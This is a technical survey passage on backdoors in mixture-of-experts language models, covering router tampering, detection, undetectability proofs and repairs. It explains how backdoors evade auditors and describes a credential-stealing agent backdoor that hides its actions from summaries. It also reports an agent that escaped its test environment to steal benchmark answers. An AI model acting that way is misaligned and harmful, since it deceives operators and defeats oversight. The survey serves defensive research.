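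The evidence also comes from an artificial question-answering task and models with at most half a billion parameters. Kimi K3 is about 5,600 times as large as the biggest of them. Khilar cites another weight-based detector, designed to find poisoned adapters, whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. In its final report, TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection, reached a similar conclusion about large and complex models.

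### Comparing activations with a matched model

An auditor who runs the suspect model can examine its activations, the numbers its layers compute for each input. Comparing them directly with a clean model's activations is not very informative, because the activations of two differently trained models differ on almost every prompt.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a way to remove most of the harmless differences first. The researchers fine-tuned a clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Few if any such prompts contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. They then scored new prompts by how far apart the two models' activations still were:

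$$s(x)=\sum_l\big\lVert h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)-h_l^{\text{matched}}(x)\big\rVert$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the hidden state at layer $l$ for the last token of the prompt. They also used a variant that compares only the directions of the hidden states.

On the second measure, prompts with the real trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts in all eight backdoored models. An auditor would not have those prompts, so the method's practical value comes from related ones. For example, when the trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, prompts merely about Harry Potter scored 6 standard deviations above average, which would give an auditor a good idea of where to look.

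This method works only if the trigger has a meaning. No ordinary prompt is close to an arbitrary string, and the researchers do not expect to find such triggers from ordinary text. BadMoE and Load Hijack both use arbitrary strings, so the method would probably reveal little about either.

This method seems harder to evade than Khilar's. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter backdoor to keep its activations close to the clean model's, it worked on only 13% to 48% of triggered inputs, down from 100%. They tried this with one backdoor, so it is far from certain that such training would weaken every backdoor.

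An MoE model could also be harder to match. When two experts have nearly equal router scores, a token can go to one expert in the suspect model and the other in the matched model. The resulting difference in activations might look like hidden behaviour.

### Probes that recognise an active backdoor

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, trained to give a high score when a certain condition holds. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. Some worked even though researchers built them from general pairs of contrasting examples that did not include the trigger.

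These results are much better than the 0.576 that Wang and colleagues got from routing and output statistics, perhaps because hidden states contain more information. In Wang and colleagues' backdoored Mixtral, the hidden states of triggered and ordinary chat prompts were visibly separate from the layer after the altered experts onward, so a probe might work on BadMoE too.

A probe can detect a backdoor only when an input contains the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a service than for inspecting a downloaded model. An attacker who knows the probe could also train the backdoor to evade it, and a probe built for one family of models may not work on another.

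Detecting a trigger also does not necessarily reveal which part of the model acts on it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. The study also compared prompts with and without a known trigger, which an auditor usually cannot do.

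The table shows what each method requires and whether its tests included MoE models.

| Method | What the auditor needs | MoE models in its tests |
|---|---|---|
| BAIT | The model's output probabilities | Mixtral and OLMoE; missed all six backdoors |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | The ability to run the model and read its attention | None |
| Neural Sentinel | The ability to run the model; the original is optional | None, although Tanveer did plant a backdoor in gpt-oss-20B |
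| Trigger recovery from weights | The original model and six clean fine-tunes | None |
| Activation matching | The suspect's activations and a clean model to train | None |

### Testing the router's own weights

None of the detection results above comes from inspecting a tampered router's weights. Zhang and colleagues altered routers in three models but tested only one detector, the load monitor.

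Unless the model is supposed to be an exact copy, an auditor needs to know how much honest fine-tuning normally changes a router. The BadMoE audit doesn't show this because both of its routers were frozen. If most fine-tuners also leave the router unchanged, any change to it would need an explanation. If they usually train it, the size of the change is probably as poor a sign of tampering as it was for experts.

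Existing weight tests would need some adaptation. Khilar's method examines the attention and feed-forward matrices and skips any that match the original exactly. Load Hijack leaves all of these unchanged, so the method would have nothing to examine unless the auditor added the router. Even then it might fail, because Zhang and colleagues trained their routers to redirect the text after the trigger, and such routers need not respond strongly to the trigger's own tokens.

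Tests for changes concentrated in a few directions are also less informative for routers. A change to one of Mixtral's routers is a matrix with only eight columns, so it has at most eight independent directions, whether or not the change is malicious.

Load Hijack may leave a more distinctive pattern, because it overloads one GPU by favouring the same two experts, numbers 6 and 7, in every layer of Mixtral. Expert numbering is arbitrary, so honest fine-tuning has no obvious reason to favour the same numbers throughout. An auditor with the original model could look for router columns at the same positions in every layer that changed together and differently from the rest. Whether this works would depend on how honest fine-tuning affects those columns. It would also help only against attacks on the hardware, because an attacker trying to change the model's answers could choose different experts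 in each layer.

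## What proofs about undetectable backdoors imply for routers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs that a backdoor can be undetectable in the strict cryptographic sense. The paper does not cover MoE models, and no published work appears to apply its theorems to routers.

Their example is a bank that hires a company to train a model for screening loan applications. A dishonest company returns a model with a backdoor and keeps a secret key, which lets it change any application slightly so that the model approves it. The bank may run any efficient test $A$, which outputs 1 for a model it flags. The test's advantage is

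$$\big|\Pr[A(\text{backdoored model})=1]-\Pr[A(\text{honest model})=1]\big|$$

A test that flags 60% of backdoored models and 10% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.5. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. Honest models here are those that the agreed training method would have produced.

### Auditors who can only query the model

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can give any model a backdoor that is undetectable to an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs. The backdoor uses digital signatures. The holder of a private key can sign a message, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody without the private key can feasibly forge one. The backdoored model checks each input for a valid signature. If the input contains one, the model outputs the attacker's chosen answer instead of its own.

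Without the private key, an auditor has practically no chance of sending a valid signature, so the model always seems to behave like the original, even if the auditor can query both. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them.

A signature is much harder to guess or forge than the triggers in the MoE experiments. Brute-force search is infeasible, and part of a signature does not activate the backdoor. Even someone who has seen many signed inputs cannot make a new one.

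An auditor who reads the weights may well notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide, but still could not find an input that activates it. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classifiers and reports that the check adds considerable computation.

In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformer language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) states that no efficient attacker can elicit the planted behaviour without the key, even with full access to the weights, but that the construction is not fully undetectable to someone with that access. An auditor might therefore find signs of an added mechanism without learning what it does, and those signs would be reason enough to reject the model.

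### Auditors who can read the weights

Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read every weight is much harder. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it is possible for two kinds of small network. Both have a single hidden layer of fixed random weights, and only the output layer is trained.

The attacker follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The tampered numbers still look random but contain a faint pattern along a secret direction. In one kind of network, detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers consider hard. In the other, it would require solving the planted clique problem, which asks whether a large random graph contains a hidden group of points that are all connected to one another. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), which puts the lattice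 version into practice, points out that the auditor may also see the training data.

These backdoors have weaknesses that the signature version does not. The attacker activates the lattice version by adding the same secret vector to any input, so anyone who compares one triggered input with its original can reuse the trigger. Someone without the key can also efficiently find input changes that work better than the planted one (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*), so the key gives its owner little extra power.

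*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to networks trained by any method, provided honest developers obfuscate their models before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its code is very hard to understand. The proof relies on a powerful form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes two programs with identical behaviour look alike. The version for language models also requires a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

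Bogdanov and colleagues consider this form of obfuscation far from practical. The theorem is also a poor match for open-weight models, because their developers publish ordinary weights and an obfuscated checkpoint would stand out immediately.

Their own theorem covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power gets an advantage of only about $\sqrt{m/n}$ in detecting the backdoor, ignoring constants and logarithms. If $n$ is 10,000 times $m$, that is about 1%. But the backdoor only makes very different inputs produce almost the same output, without letting the attacker choose that output.

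Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, come closest to the case of a dishonest redistributor, because their attacker starts from an image classifier that somebody else has trained. The attacker adds random noise and a hidden pattern to some of the weights. According to their theorem, no efficient test can reliably distinguish the result from a copy with only the noise added, even with access to the original weights. An auditor would see that the weights had changed but could not tell whether the change was only noise.

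Eggen and colleagues object that normal training doesn't produce noisy copies. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because a noisy copy gives the same answers as the clean original and a sound detector should pass it. That is a good answer if the auditor must decide whether a model contains a backdoor, but a hub could instead refuse any model with unexplained noise in its weights.

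The experiments also favor the attacker less than the theorem does. On photographs of house numbers, one network scored 94.3% both unmodified and with noise alone, but averaged 85.2% with the backdoor, a difference that a simple accuracy test would usually detect. The theorem describes what happens as the layers become ever wider, so this result does not contradict it, but the guarantee did not hold for that network at its actual size. A vision transformer lost much less accuracy, between 0.2 and 1.4 points.

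Eggen and colleagues also present an attack on image classifiers, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable and assume that the auditor has no clean model.

| Result | Models covered | What the auditor sees | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any | Outputs only | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random layers | One hidden layer of fixed random weights | All weights and training data | Lattice or planted clique problems are hard |
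| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks that honest developers also obfuscate | All weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | All weights | None, although the proof that others cannot exploit the backdoor assumes that lattice problems are hard |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers, compared with noisy copies | All weights | A statistical problem related to planted clique is hard |

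### Whether the proofs apply to routers

The signature theorem applies to MoE models as it does to any other model, so a customer who can use a model only through a chat window cannot rule out a backdoor. But the theorem does not depend on routing, and the attacker could put the signature check anywhere in the model. Applying the other proofs to a tampered router requires inference, and several of their premises do not hold there.

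The proofs for random layers compare a backdoored model with a freshly trained honest one. They do not cover an auditor who holds the original weights, because in their setting the attacker trains the model and no earlier version exists. They therefore fit best when the original publisher did the tampering, and their guarantee of undetectability does not extend to a redistributor who passes off an altered checkpoint as an exact copy.

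Only the theorem of Choudhary and colleagues resembles the case where a redistributor fine-tunes the model, and it uses random noise in place of the fine-tuning.

The proofs for random layers rely on knowing that untampered weights are independent draws from a bell curve. A trained router's weights have no such known distribution, so an attacker can't use these proofs, but an auditor also has no standard for judging a router on its own.

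Noise is not a good substitute. Choudhary and colleagues require a classifier's top answer to lead by enough that noise almost never changes it. In a router, noise would change the outcome of some near-ties between experts. The noisy copy might then give different answers from the original, and the argument that the copy must count as clean would fail.

Mixtral's router compresses 4,096 numbers into eight scores, much like the first layer in the theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues. But their proof relies on the inputs being whole numbers from a limited range. Hidden states can take fractional values, and anyone with the router's weights can use ordinary linear algebra, without knowing any secret, to find very different hidden states with practically the same scores.

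A linear router with top-k selection is too simple to check a digital signature. An attack like Load Hijack leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so the signature theorem does not guarantee that it is undetectable.

An attacker who can also change the earlier layers could make them check the signature and record the result in the hidden state, so that the router only has to read it. The router's weights might then look ordinary. An auditor who wants to rule out a cryptographic trigger must therefore inspect the layers that feed the router as well as the router.

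A router's simplicity does not make it safe, because the random-layer networks are also simple and can still hide a secret direction from anyone who reads their weights. Even if an auditor found a suspicious direction in a router, it could be difficult to find text that moves the hidden state along it, because the text passes through many layers first. However, no proof shows that this search is infeasible.

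### Theorems that favour the defender

Some proofs show that defence is possible. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a defender who checks each input as it arrives. They describe a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function and a source of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker makes a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger, but differs from the clean one on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs.
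4. The defender receives either the clean function with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which.

The defender can learn a new function from the suspect function's outputs on ordinary inputs, then compare the two functions on the input being checked. If their outputs differ, that input is probably the trigger. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for every class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently, provided $\varepsilon$ is small enough. But they proved that no efficient defence works for all circuits of moderate size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

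A router seems to be on the favourable side of this divide, because whether expert A scores higher than expert B depends only on the sign of a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, and algorithms can learn such rules efficiently. The deep network that computes the hidden state is much closer to a general circuit.

The guarantee for the router is narrow, though. Its strength depends on $\varepsilon$ multiplied by the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. For comparing two experts in Mixtral, the VC dimension is 4,096. With the constants in the proof, a defender with unlimited computing power is sure of winning 90% of the time only if

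$$15\times 4{,}096\times\varepsilon\le 0.1$$

The altered router could then change its answer on at most about one ordinary token in 600,000. Load Hijack probably changed far more than that in Mixtral, since perplexity rose by about a third. The trigger in the game is also drawn at random from ordinary inputs, whereas a real attacker chooses it. Christiano and colleagues made this rule because hiding a backdoor would otherwise be too easy.

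*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The paper illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but is wrong on 15% of inputs. To find 7 + 5, the defender can pick a random number such as 20, use the program to compute 7 + 20 and 5 − 20, and then use it again to add the two results. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 7 + 5 itself wrong.

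The method needs only queries and works even if the attacker designed the model. But it requires the true answers to closely follow a suitable pattern, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Nobody has shown that a language model's replies follow such a pattern.

The router's scores are exactly linear, so the method might seem ideal for repairing them. But a tampered router is exactly linear too. If $W'$ is its altered matrix, then for any random vector $u$

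$$(x+u)W'-uW'=xW'$$

The defender would get the attacker's scores back. The method corrects departures from a linear pattern, and changing the router's weights creates none.

Goldwasser and colleagues also analysed a defence that averages a model's answers over copies of the input with slight noise added. The defence works if the true answers vary smoothly and the trigger changes the input by less than the noise does. Text triggers replace or add whole tokens, so it is unclear what noise would cancel them and still leave the prompt usable.

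Further training is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any neural network, with little increase in size, so that ordinary gradient-based training does not change it. An operator who fine-tuned such a model would at least notice that the training had no effect.

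## Removing or disabling a suspected backdoor

An operator who suspects a backdoor can discard the model, and often should. But this also loses any useful fine-tuning, so the operator may prefer to repair the weights or restrict what the model can do. The options depend mainly on whether the operator knows the trigger and has a trusted reference.

### General-purpose repairs

Some defences need neither. Wang and colleagues tried six of them on a Mixtral model with BadMoE's insult backdoor:

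- ONION screens each prompt and deletes words that make the text look improbable to a language model.
- Clean fine-tuning continues training on ordinary examples.
- Pruning removes weights that seem unimportant.
- Quantization here reduces the weights to 4-bit precision.
- Changed decoding alters how the model picks its next token.
- CROW, introduced in *CROW* (2024), fine-tunes the model with a penalty that keeps hidden states pointing in similar directions from one layer to the next.

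The table gives attack success rates from one training run. It includes three backdoors that altered the same experts and attention layers but used ordinary phrases as triggers. The last column shows an AI judge's rating, out of 10, of the BadMoE model's replies to prompts without the trigger.

| Defence | BadMoE | "Bad Magic" | "OpenAI" | "Current year" | Helpfulness, BadMoE model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
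| None | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 5.89 |
| ONION | 96.0% | 36.5% | 46.5% | 67.0% | 5.08 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 98.5% | 90.0% | 76.0% | 86.5% | 5.96 |
| Pruning | 85.5% | 82.0% | 19.5% | 11.0% | 5.50 |
| Quantization | 99.0% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 5.90 |
| Changed decoding | 98.0% | 94.5% | 95.5% | 98.0% | 5.64 |
| CROW | 81.5% | 34.0% | 0% | 36.0% | 5.31 |

None of the six methods brought BadMoE's attack success rate below 80%. Longer training, with three passes over 4,000 clean examples, still left it at 92.5%. That training used LoRA, and Wang and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning.

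They suggest that the altered experts escape correction because ordinary text seldom reaches them. This follows from how training works. If $L$ is the training loss, $\theta_i$ the weights of expert $i$, $y_t$ the layer's output for token $t$ and $\alpha_i(x_t)$ the weight that the router gives the expert, then with the routing held fixed

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}=\sum_{t\,:\,i\text{ runs}}\alpha_i(x_t)\left(\frac{\partial E_i(x_t)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_t}$$

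A token that does not go to expert $i$ contributes nothing to the sum. In OLMoE, the two altered experts ran on 1.9% and 0.3% of ordinary tokens, while the average expert ran on 12.5%, so they would learn from about a seventh and a fortieth as many tokens.

However, this explanation fits Mixtral, the model in the table, poorly. Its altered experts ran on 19.6% and 22.4% of ordinary tokens, not far below the average of 25%. The three phrase-triggered backdoors also used those experts, and CROW weakened all of them much more than it weakened BadMoE.

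Clean fine-tuning probably fails mainly because a backdoored model already answers ordinary prompts well, so the training has little to correct and the clean data never elicits the triggered reply. Dense models have the same problem. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, planted six backdoors in each of two dense models with about 4 billion parameters. After clean fine-tuning, the backdoors still had average success rates of 69% and 65%. After CROW, another defence, the average was 63% in one model and 5% in the other, where CROW also reduced measured capability by 15% and raised the rate of harmful replies by 20 percentage points.

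ONION's failure has little to do with experts. Wang and colleagues chose BadMoE's optimised trigger partly because it does not look improbable. In a separate test on Mixtral, ONION cut the success rate of a rare-word trigger by about 60 points, whether they had altered two experts or all of them in the layer. It cut the optimised trigger's success rate by only 1 to 3 points on Mixtral, and by 17 to 19 points on OLMoE.

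*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* reports that BadSwitch also survived ONION and partial retraining, with attack success rates of 65% to 94% in Switch Transformer. However, BadSwitch seldom works with ordinary routing code, even without these defenses.

### Deleting or bypassing experts

Wang and colleagues also tested two repairs designed for MoE models. The first deletes little-used experts from every layer. The second leaves every expert in the file but blocks the least-used ones, two per layer in Mixtral and eight in OLMoE, and sends their tokens to the highest-scoring experts that remain. Neither repair requires knowing the trigger or having a trusted reference.

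| Model and repair | Attack success rate | Helpfulness | Summary score (ROUGE-1) | Accuracy on product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, none | 100% | 5.89 | 38.2 | 74.8% |
| Mixtral, deletion | 0% | 3.27 | 29.8 | 46.3% |
| Mixtral, rerouting | 18.0% | 5.30 | 36.0 | 56.3% |
| OLMoE, none | 100% | 5.43 | 31.6 | 52.0% |
| OLMoE, deletion | 0% | 2.93 | 5.9 | 24.0% |
| OLMoE, rerouting | 0.5% | 4.47 | 22.1 | 47.0% |

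Wang and colleagues deleted every expert that ran on less than 25% of tokens in Mixtral or 12.5% in OLMoE. This stopped the attack but ruined both models. Each cut-off equals the model's average expert usage, so the deletion probably removed about half the experts or more, which helps explain the damage.

A lower cut-off might work in OLMoE, where 2% would have caught both altered experts on the counts above. In Mixtral, the cut-off would have to stay above 22.4%, which leaves almost no room to lower it.

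The size of the expert pool matters for rerouting too. If the two blocked experts in a Mixtral layer are the altered ones, the repair disturbs 21% of that layer's expert assignments. In OLMoE, eight experts that each run on 1.9% of tokens would account for less than 2% of assignments. Unusual experts are also easier to identify in a large pool. Mixtral's altered experts were used only slightly less than average, and the backdoor still worked 18% of the time after rerouting, which suggests that the ranking missed at least one of them. When Wang and colleagues switched off both experts directly, the insult never appeared.

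The paper concludes that rerouting harms Mixtral more because of its smaller pool of experts, but its figures are mixed. Mixtral lost more accuracy on product reviews, while OLMoE lost more helpfulness and 30% of its summary score, against 6% for Mixtral. An expert that is idle on one task can be essential to another. Two OLMoE experts, for example, were seldom used in chat but handled much of the summarising. An operator who tries rerouting should therefore rank the experts on every kind of work the model will do.

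Both repairs also rely on the attacker having chosen little-used experts. When Wang and colleagues planted the insult backdoor in the busiest experts instead, it still worked on 84.5% of triggered prompts in Mixtral and 94.7% in OLMoE. An attacker who expected either repair could choose busy experts and accept the slightly lower success rate. The operator would then remove unaltered experts and keep the altered ones.

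### Retraining a tampered router

Load Hijack calls for a different repair because the experts are clean. Zhang and colleagues took the altered Mixtral out of service and retrained only its router on ordinary web text, without using the trigger. They combined the usual next-token objective with a load-balancing penalty:

$$L_{\text{balance}}=N\sum_{e=1}^{N} f_e P_e$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts, $f_e$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $e$, and $P_e$ is the average probability that the router assigns to that expert. The penalty is 1 when four experts are used equally and 2 when two of the four split all the tokens equally.

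| Mixtral router | Ordinary assignments to target experts | Triggered assignments to target experts | Perplexity, ordinary text | Perplexity, triggered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.5% | 24.5% | 9.10 | 9.18 |
| Tampered | 23.4% | 94.5% | 12.20 | 13.10 |
| Retrained | 24.1% | 24.3% | 11.15 | 12.27 |

Retraining reduced the gap between triggered and ordinary routing from 71.1 percentage points to 0.2. It took 2.8 hours, about a third as long as planting the attack. This is a very good result against the slowdown, but Zhang and colleagues report it for only one model.

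Retraining the router undid only about a third of the perplexity increase that tampering caused on ordinary text. The trigger still raises perplexity by 1.12 with the retrained router, compared with 0.90 with the tampered one and 0.08 with the original. The retrained router must therefore still treat some triggered tokens differently, even though the target experts' total share looks normal.

The repair might well fail on a router that someone had altered to change the model's answers, because the load-balancing penalty measures how evenly the experts share the work, not whether each token goes to a suitable expert. Suppose a trigger makes a router swap expert A's tokens with expert B's, and C's with D's. If each expert handled a quarter of the tokens before the swap, each still does afterwards, and the penalty stays at 1. The next-token objective would not help directly either, because the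 training text never contains the trigger.

Retraining might still disrupt such a switch by accident. The overload disappeared even though the tampered router already spread ordinary text fairly evenly across experts, which left the penalty little to correct. Zhang and colleagues do not separate the effects of the two objectives, so it is unclear why the repair worked.

### Repairs that use a trigger

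An operator who has found the trigger could block it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* calls this brittle and easy to get around, and fragments of a trigger can activate some backdoors.

Another approach is to put the trigger into ordinary prompts and train the model to answer them normally. In Kim and colleagues' tests, this cut insults and planted refusals to 1% or less. But a backdoor that inserted a secret key into code still worked on 84% to 92% of triggered prompts. The training examples were general instructions, so the model probably learned to ignore the trigger in such prompts but not in programming tasks.

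Kim and colleagues' own method, NEEDLE, edits the weights without further training. It subtracts the model's average hidden state on ordinary examples from its average on triggered ones, which gives a backdoor direction $b$ at each layer. It then changes each matrix $W$ that writes to the hidden state:

$$W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

where $u$ is the part of $b$ that does not overlap with four directions involved in refusing harmful requests. The new matrix can't write anything along $b$, and its output along the refusal directions stays the same. A further small correction offsets the effect of edits in earlier layers.

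NEEDLE reduced average attack success from above 99% to 1.7% in one model and 5.0% in the other, with less than 1% loss of capability. In one test, removing the backdoor direction raised harmful replies by 14 points when refusals were not protected and by 6 points when they were. NEEDLE did worst on backdoors that make the model refuse, where attack success remained as high as 15.5%, because these backdoors resemble the refusal behaviour it protects.

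Kim and colleagues tested only dense models. In an MoE model, the edit would have to cover the output matrix of every expert that might write along $b$.

If the trigger can't be found, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a second backdoor with a known trigger, then training the model to answer normally when that trigger appears. This may also disable the unknown backdoor if the two rely on some of the same internal mechanisms. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) supports the idea. In Llama-3.1-8B, a dense model, training away one backdoor also removed others, and the effect grew with the share of training examples that contained the trigger. BadMoE could be harder to remove this way, because the router might never send the known trigger to the two altered experts.

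### Restoring the original weights

An operator who has a trusted copy of the original model can skip most removal methods. Load Hijack changes only the router, so the operator can restore the original Mixtral exactly by copying back about 2 megabytes of weights. This is faster than retraining.

BadMoE is almost as easy to disable, because comparing the model with the original locates the two altered experts, and restoring their clean versions stops the planted reply. Restoring only the router would have no effect.

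If a redistributor has fine-tuned the whole model, every expert differs from the original, and restoring them all removes the improvements from fine-tuning along with any backdoor. The operator would do better to start from the clean original and repeat the fine-tuning with data they trust.

Restoring only the original router can harm a fine-tuned model. Liang and colleagues' safety-tuned OLMoE became much less safe when it used its original routing. If the original publisher tampered with the model, the operator has no clean weights to restore.

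### Limiting damage after deployment

An operator who can't rule out a backdoor can still limit what the model is able to do. This matters most for agents, which issue tool calls such as commands to run a program or upload a file. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. The backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. When the models were set to produce their most predictable output, their replies never mentioned the upload, so operators can't rely on an agent's summary of its actions to reveal one.

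One defence checks each tool call before it runs. A small classifier, trained on other tool calls, screens every call and passes the most suspicious to a language model, which uses the conversation to assess whether the user's request justifies the call. In a test on 10,007 calls, the system caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, with an average delay of about half a second. The classifier alone took 4 milliseconds but wrongly flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls.

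The monitor doesn't use the model's weights, so it should work equally well on an MoE agent. But every malicious call in the test was the same upload command, and Pallakonda and colleagues say that other payloads may behave differently. False alarms are another problem, because an agent that makes 50 legitimate calls in one task has a 58% chance of triggering at least one if errors are independent. Withholding credentials and network access that the task doesn't require would prevent this particular theft even without a monitor.

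An operator can counter Load Hijack by moving experts between GPUs, because the attack depends on the target experts sharing one. In OLMoE, which has eight targets per layer, placing two on each of four GPUs would spread triggered traffic almost evenly. In Mixtral, which has two per layer, putting them on separate GPUs would roughly halve the load on the busiest GPU. The operator doesn't need to know which experts are the targets, because shuffling the placement separately in each layer would usually break up the arrangement the attacker planned for.

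Neither measure helps when the harm is in the text itself. A backdoored classifier that labels a hostile review "positive" does not call a tool or overload a GPU. The operator would have to compare its labels with those of an independently sourced model or have people check a sample, though a sample would probably miss a trigger that someone uses only occasionally.

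## What has been found in public repositories and industry tests

Nobody appears to have publicly reported a case of router tampering in a distributed model. The closest case from a public repository is a popular text classifier that researchers suspect contains a backdoor, but it has no router. The other known cases are either attacks that don't change the weights or backdoors that researchers built themselves.

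The lack of reports is more reassuring if someone would probably have found and reported a tampered model. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that at least one exists on a public hub. If there is a 90% chance that someone would have reported such a model by now, the lack of reports should lower the estimate to about 1%. If that chance is only 5%, the estimate should fall to about 9.5%.

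The second figure is probably more realistic. File scanners do not examine what the weights compute, and Zhang and colleagues' load monitor raises an alarm only while someone is using the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that a modified model can seem normal. An operator who saw the planted behaviour once might also dismiss it as an ordinary mistake.

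### A suspected backdoor on Hugging Face

*CLIBE* (2024), one of the few attempts to look for backdoors in the weights of public models, scanned 49 language models that each had more than 100 downloads a month. Hugging Face hosted over 800,000 models at the time.

Their detector makes a small change to a model's weights that pushes a few examples towards a chosen label. It then checks whether the same change pushes other examples towards that label, which happens much more readily in a backdoored model. The detector's score is an entropy, which is low when the model gives the label to the other examples with very similar confidence. In one comparison of toxicity classifiers, a backdoored model scored 1.11 and a benign one scored 2.89.

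The detector flagged three of the 49 models. These could all be false alarms, because the detector's false-alarm rate reached 7.5% in some tests, and at that rate 49 benign models would produce three or four. The researchers therefore tried inputs containing three known types of trigger. Two of the flagged models, with scores of around 1.9, made few mistakes. The third scored 1.1, almost the same as the known backdoored classifier, and mislabelled 96% of the inputs with one type of trigger. This type depends on how predictable the wording is and doesn't require any particular word.

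The third model detects toxic comments and is a version of BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model. It had more than 190,000 downloads in one month in spring 2024. If it has a backdoor, someone who knows the trigger could probably make it misjudge comments at will.

The researchers present this only as a hypothesis. A badly trained classifier might also fail on strangely worded text, although the other two flagged models handled such text. Proving the hypothesis would require evidence such as the poisoned training data or an admission by the model's maker. When the researchers contacted Hugging Face, its staff thanked them and suggested discussing the model on the site's forum.

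One backdoored model in 49 would also be weak evidence of how common backdoors are. Even if the 49 were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 11%.

### Proven cases that do not involve a router

Hugging Face also hosts BadSeek, a model whose maker announced that it contains a backdoor. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* explains that BadSeek inserts security flaws into some of the code it writes, and the model's Hugging Face page is titled *Backdoored Model*. BadSeek shows that someone can distribute a backdoored model through ordinary channels, but it is not evidence that anyone has done so secretly.

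Malicious code is easier to confirm than malicious weights because an analyst can read it, but automated scanners can still miss it. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, planted backdoors in chat templates, the small programs that turn a conversation into the text a model receives. They changed no weights, and their templates passed every automated scan on the largest model hub. An attacker could do the same to an MoE model without changing its router.

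Opening a suspicious model can itself be risky. In September 2026, Pillar Security, which sells AI security products, reported that inspecting a model in Unsloth Studio could let an attacker run code on the user's machine. Unsloth is also one of the largest redistributors of modified models.

An intrusion relevant to tampering on the hub itself occurred in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a benchmark. PentesterLab (2026) reports that the agent took roughly 17,600 actions across Hugging Face's cloud systems, internal networks and source control. The security company HiddenLayer has studied the files the agent left in public repositories.

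Someone can steal benchmark answers without changing any model, but an intruder with access to stored checkpoints could replace a popular one at its official address and perhaps change the checksum shown beside it.

### Modified models that people download on purpose

Many users deliberately choose weights that differ from the original. Abliteration, a modification that takes little compute, removes a model's ability to refuse requests by finding a direction in the model associated with refusal and subtracting it from the weights. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* reports that Hugging Face has abliterated versions of most popular open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Alice, which sells AI safety services, puts recent downloads of such models in the millions.

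A backdoor is easy to hide in a model modified to remove refusals. The original publisher is unlikely to offer one, so users have to trust a third party, who is often anonymous. Comparing the model with the original will also show many changed weights even when the third party is honest.

The router may be an exception. Abliteration normally edits matrices that write to the hidden state, while a router only reads from it, so a changed router in an abliterated MoE model would need explaining. It would not prove tampering, because someone could have changed the routing to weaken refusals, which experiments by Jiang, Huang and colleagues suggest is possible.

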